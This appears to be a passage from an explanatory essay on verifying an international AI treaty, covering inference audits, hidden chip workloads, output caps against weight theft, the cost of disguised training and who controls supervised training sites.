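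Even an honest operator's answers don't always match. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which a chip adds them can slightly change the result, and that order can depend on which other requests the chip is processing. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the answers then diverge. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an audit that measures how far a result is from an ideal, more precise calculation. Rounding should produce small, predictable differences, while a substitute model or heavy quantisation should produce larger ones. *DiFR* (2025) describes a related check in which the operator and inspector use the same random numbers to pick tokens.

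Software can also remove the differences. *CoRun* (2026) ran 32 prompts on each of three models, first one at a time and then all together, and every answer matched exactly. But 96 matches are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3 per cent, the answers were at most eight tokens long, and the test did not include an operator trying to cheat.

A matching answer shows that the logged work is genuine, but the chip may have done other work too. If a chip can generate 2,600 tokens a second and its log records only 1,300 a second, inspectors need to know what it did with the rest of its time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests sampling the data that enter and leave each chip, and checking that most of the memory holds declared weights or random filler. Encryption between the chips would make the samples harder to use.

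A device that records all data entering and leaving the building is less intrusive. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explains that such a device wouldn't directly prevent hidden work but could stop the results from getting out. A tight cap on the rate of output, which RAND lists as a protection against theft, would help. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that secretly sending out a model with 70 billion weights at 5 kilobits a second would take over three years.

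These checks may establish that a site does only inference, but that may not be what treaty inspectors need to know. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the overall split between training and inference reveals little about secret development. INTELLECT-2 supports this objection, because a site that generated answers for such a project would be running exactly the model it had declared and could pass every test described here. Inspectors would also have to ask where the answers go and why the weights keep changing.

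### Would it be enough to make secret training expensive?

Supporters can accept all these gaps and still argue that the system doesn't have to catch everyone. If training outside supervised sites costs much more, most companies will prefer to train legally, and those that don't will fall behind.

The experiments give some idea of how much extra time and computing power a disguise requires. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so the same work would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The disguise that worked best against the building's power meter didn't slow the chips, but in a small experiment it made learning less efficient. Kimpson and colleagues found that the operator needed 93 per cent more computing power to reach the same result, and 13 per cent of the disguised runs still escaped detection after a day.

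A cost increase of this size delays a developer for a limited time. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, having to use 3.3 times as much computing power sets a developer back by about 13 months, and a 93 per cent increase by seven months. That could be enough time to repair the software flaws a new model can exploit, but a patient state could wait. The MIRI draft tries to stop these efficiency gains by restricting research, but those restrictions would be much harder to verify than electricity use.

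The reply is more convincing for the largest models, because a secret developer would have to buy chips without attracting attention, divide them between sites, accept slower training and hope that nobody on the staff talks. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this kind of research, so interviews and whistleblower protection could reveal projects that monitoring power use would miss. Small projects that fine-tune an existing model avoid most of these difficulties. Supervising training therefore seems a reasonable way to slow the development of more capable models, but a poor way to ensure that everything people run locally stays harmless.

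### Power over the training sites

Whoever supervises training also decides who may do it. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the council in charge. Each could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body, and inspectors from both countries would have to give written approval for every training run above 10²² FLOP. Switzerland could keep using its Apertus model, but it couldn't train a successor of the same size without an exemption. Even a much smaller successor would need American and Chinese approval.

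A joint project would have similar power over the finished model. Its members would choose the languages in the training text, the questions the model refuses and the date of each release. A country with its own copy could adapt it a little, but would depend on the project for a better model.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligent system with little public oversight. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their argument is strong for readers who expect such a system soon. Readers who don't will compare the treaty with today's market, in which dozens of organisations train large models and publish many of them, and may reasonably find the loss of independence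 too great.

Kryś and colleagues describe the opposite ideal, in which people pool their chips to train models that they own together. This would make dependence on a few companies or governments less likely, and hospitals could contribute to training without handing over their patients' data. The lack of central control is the main attraction for supporters, but it is also the main worry for critics, because nobody could stop a dangerous training run.

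Inspection bodies can make it harder for powerful members to protect their allies. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposes a network to monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with inspections modelled partly on those for chemical weapons. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically. Under existing treaties, a state usually has to accuse another first, and it may stay silent if the suspect has a powerful ally.
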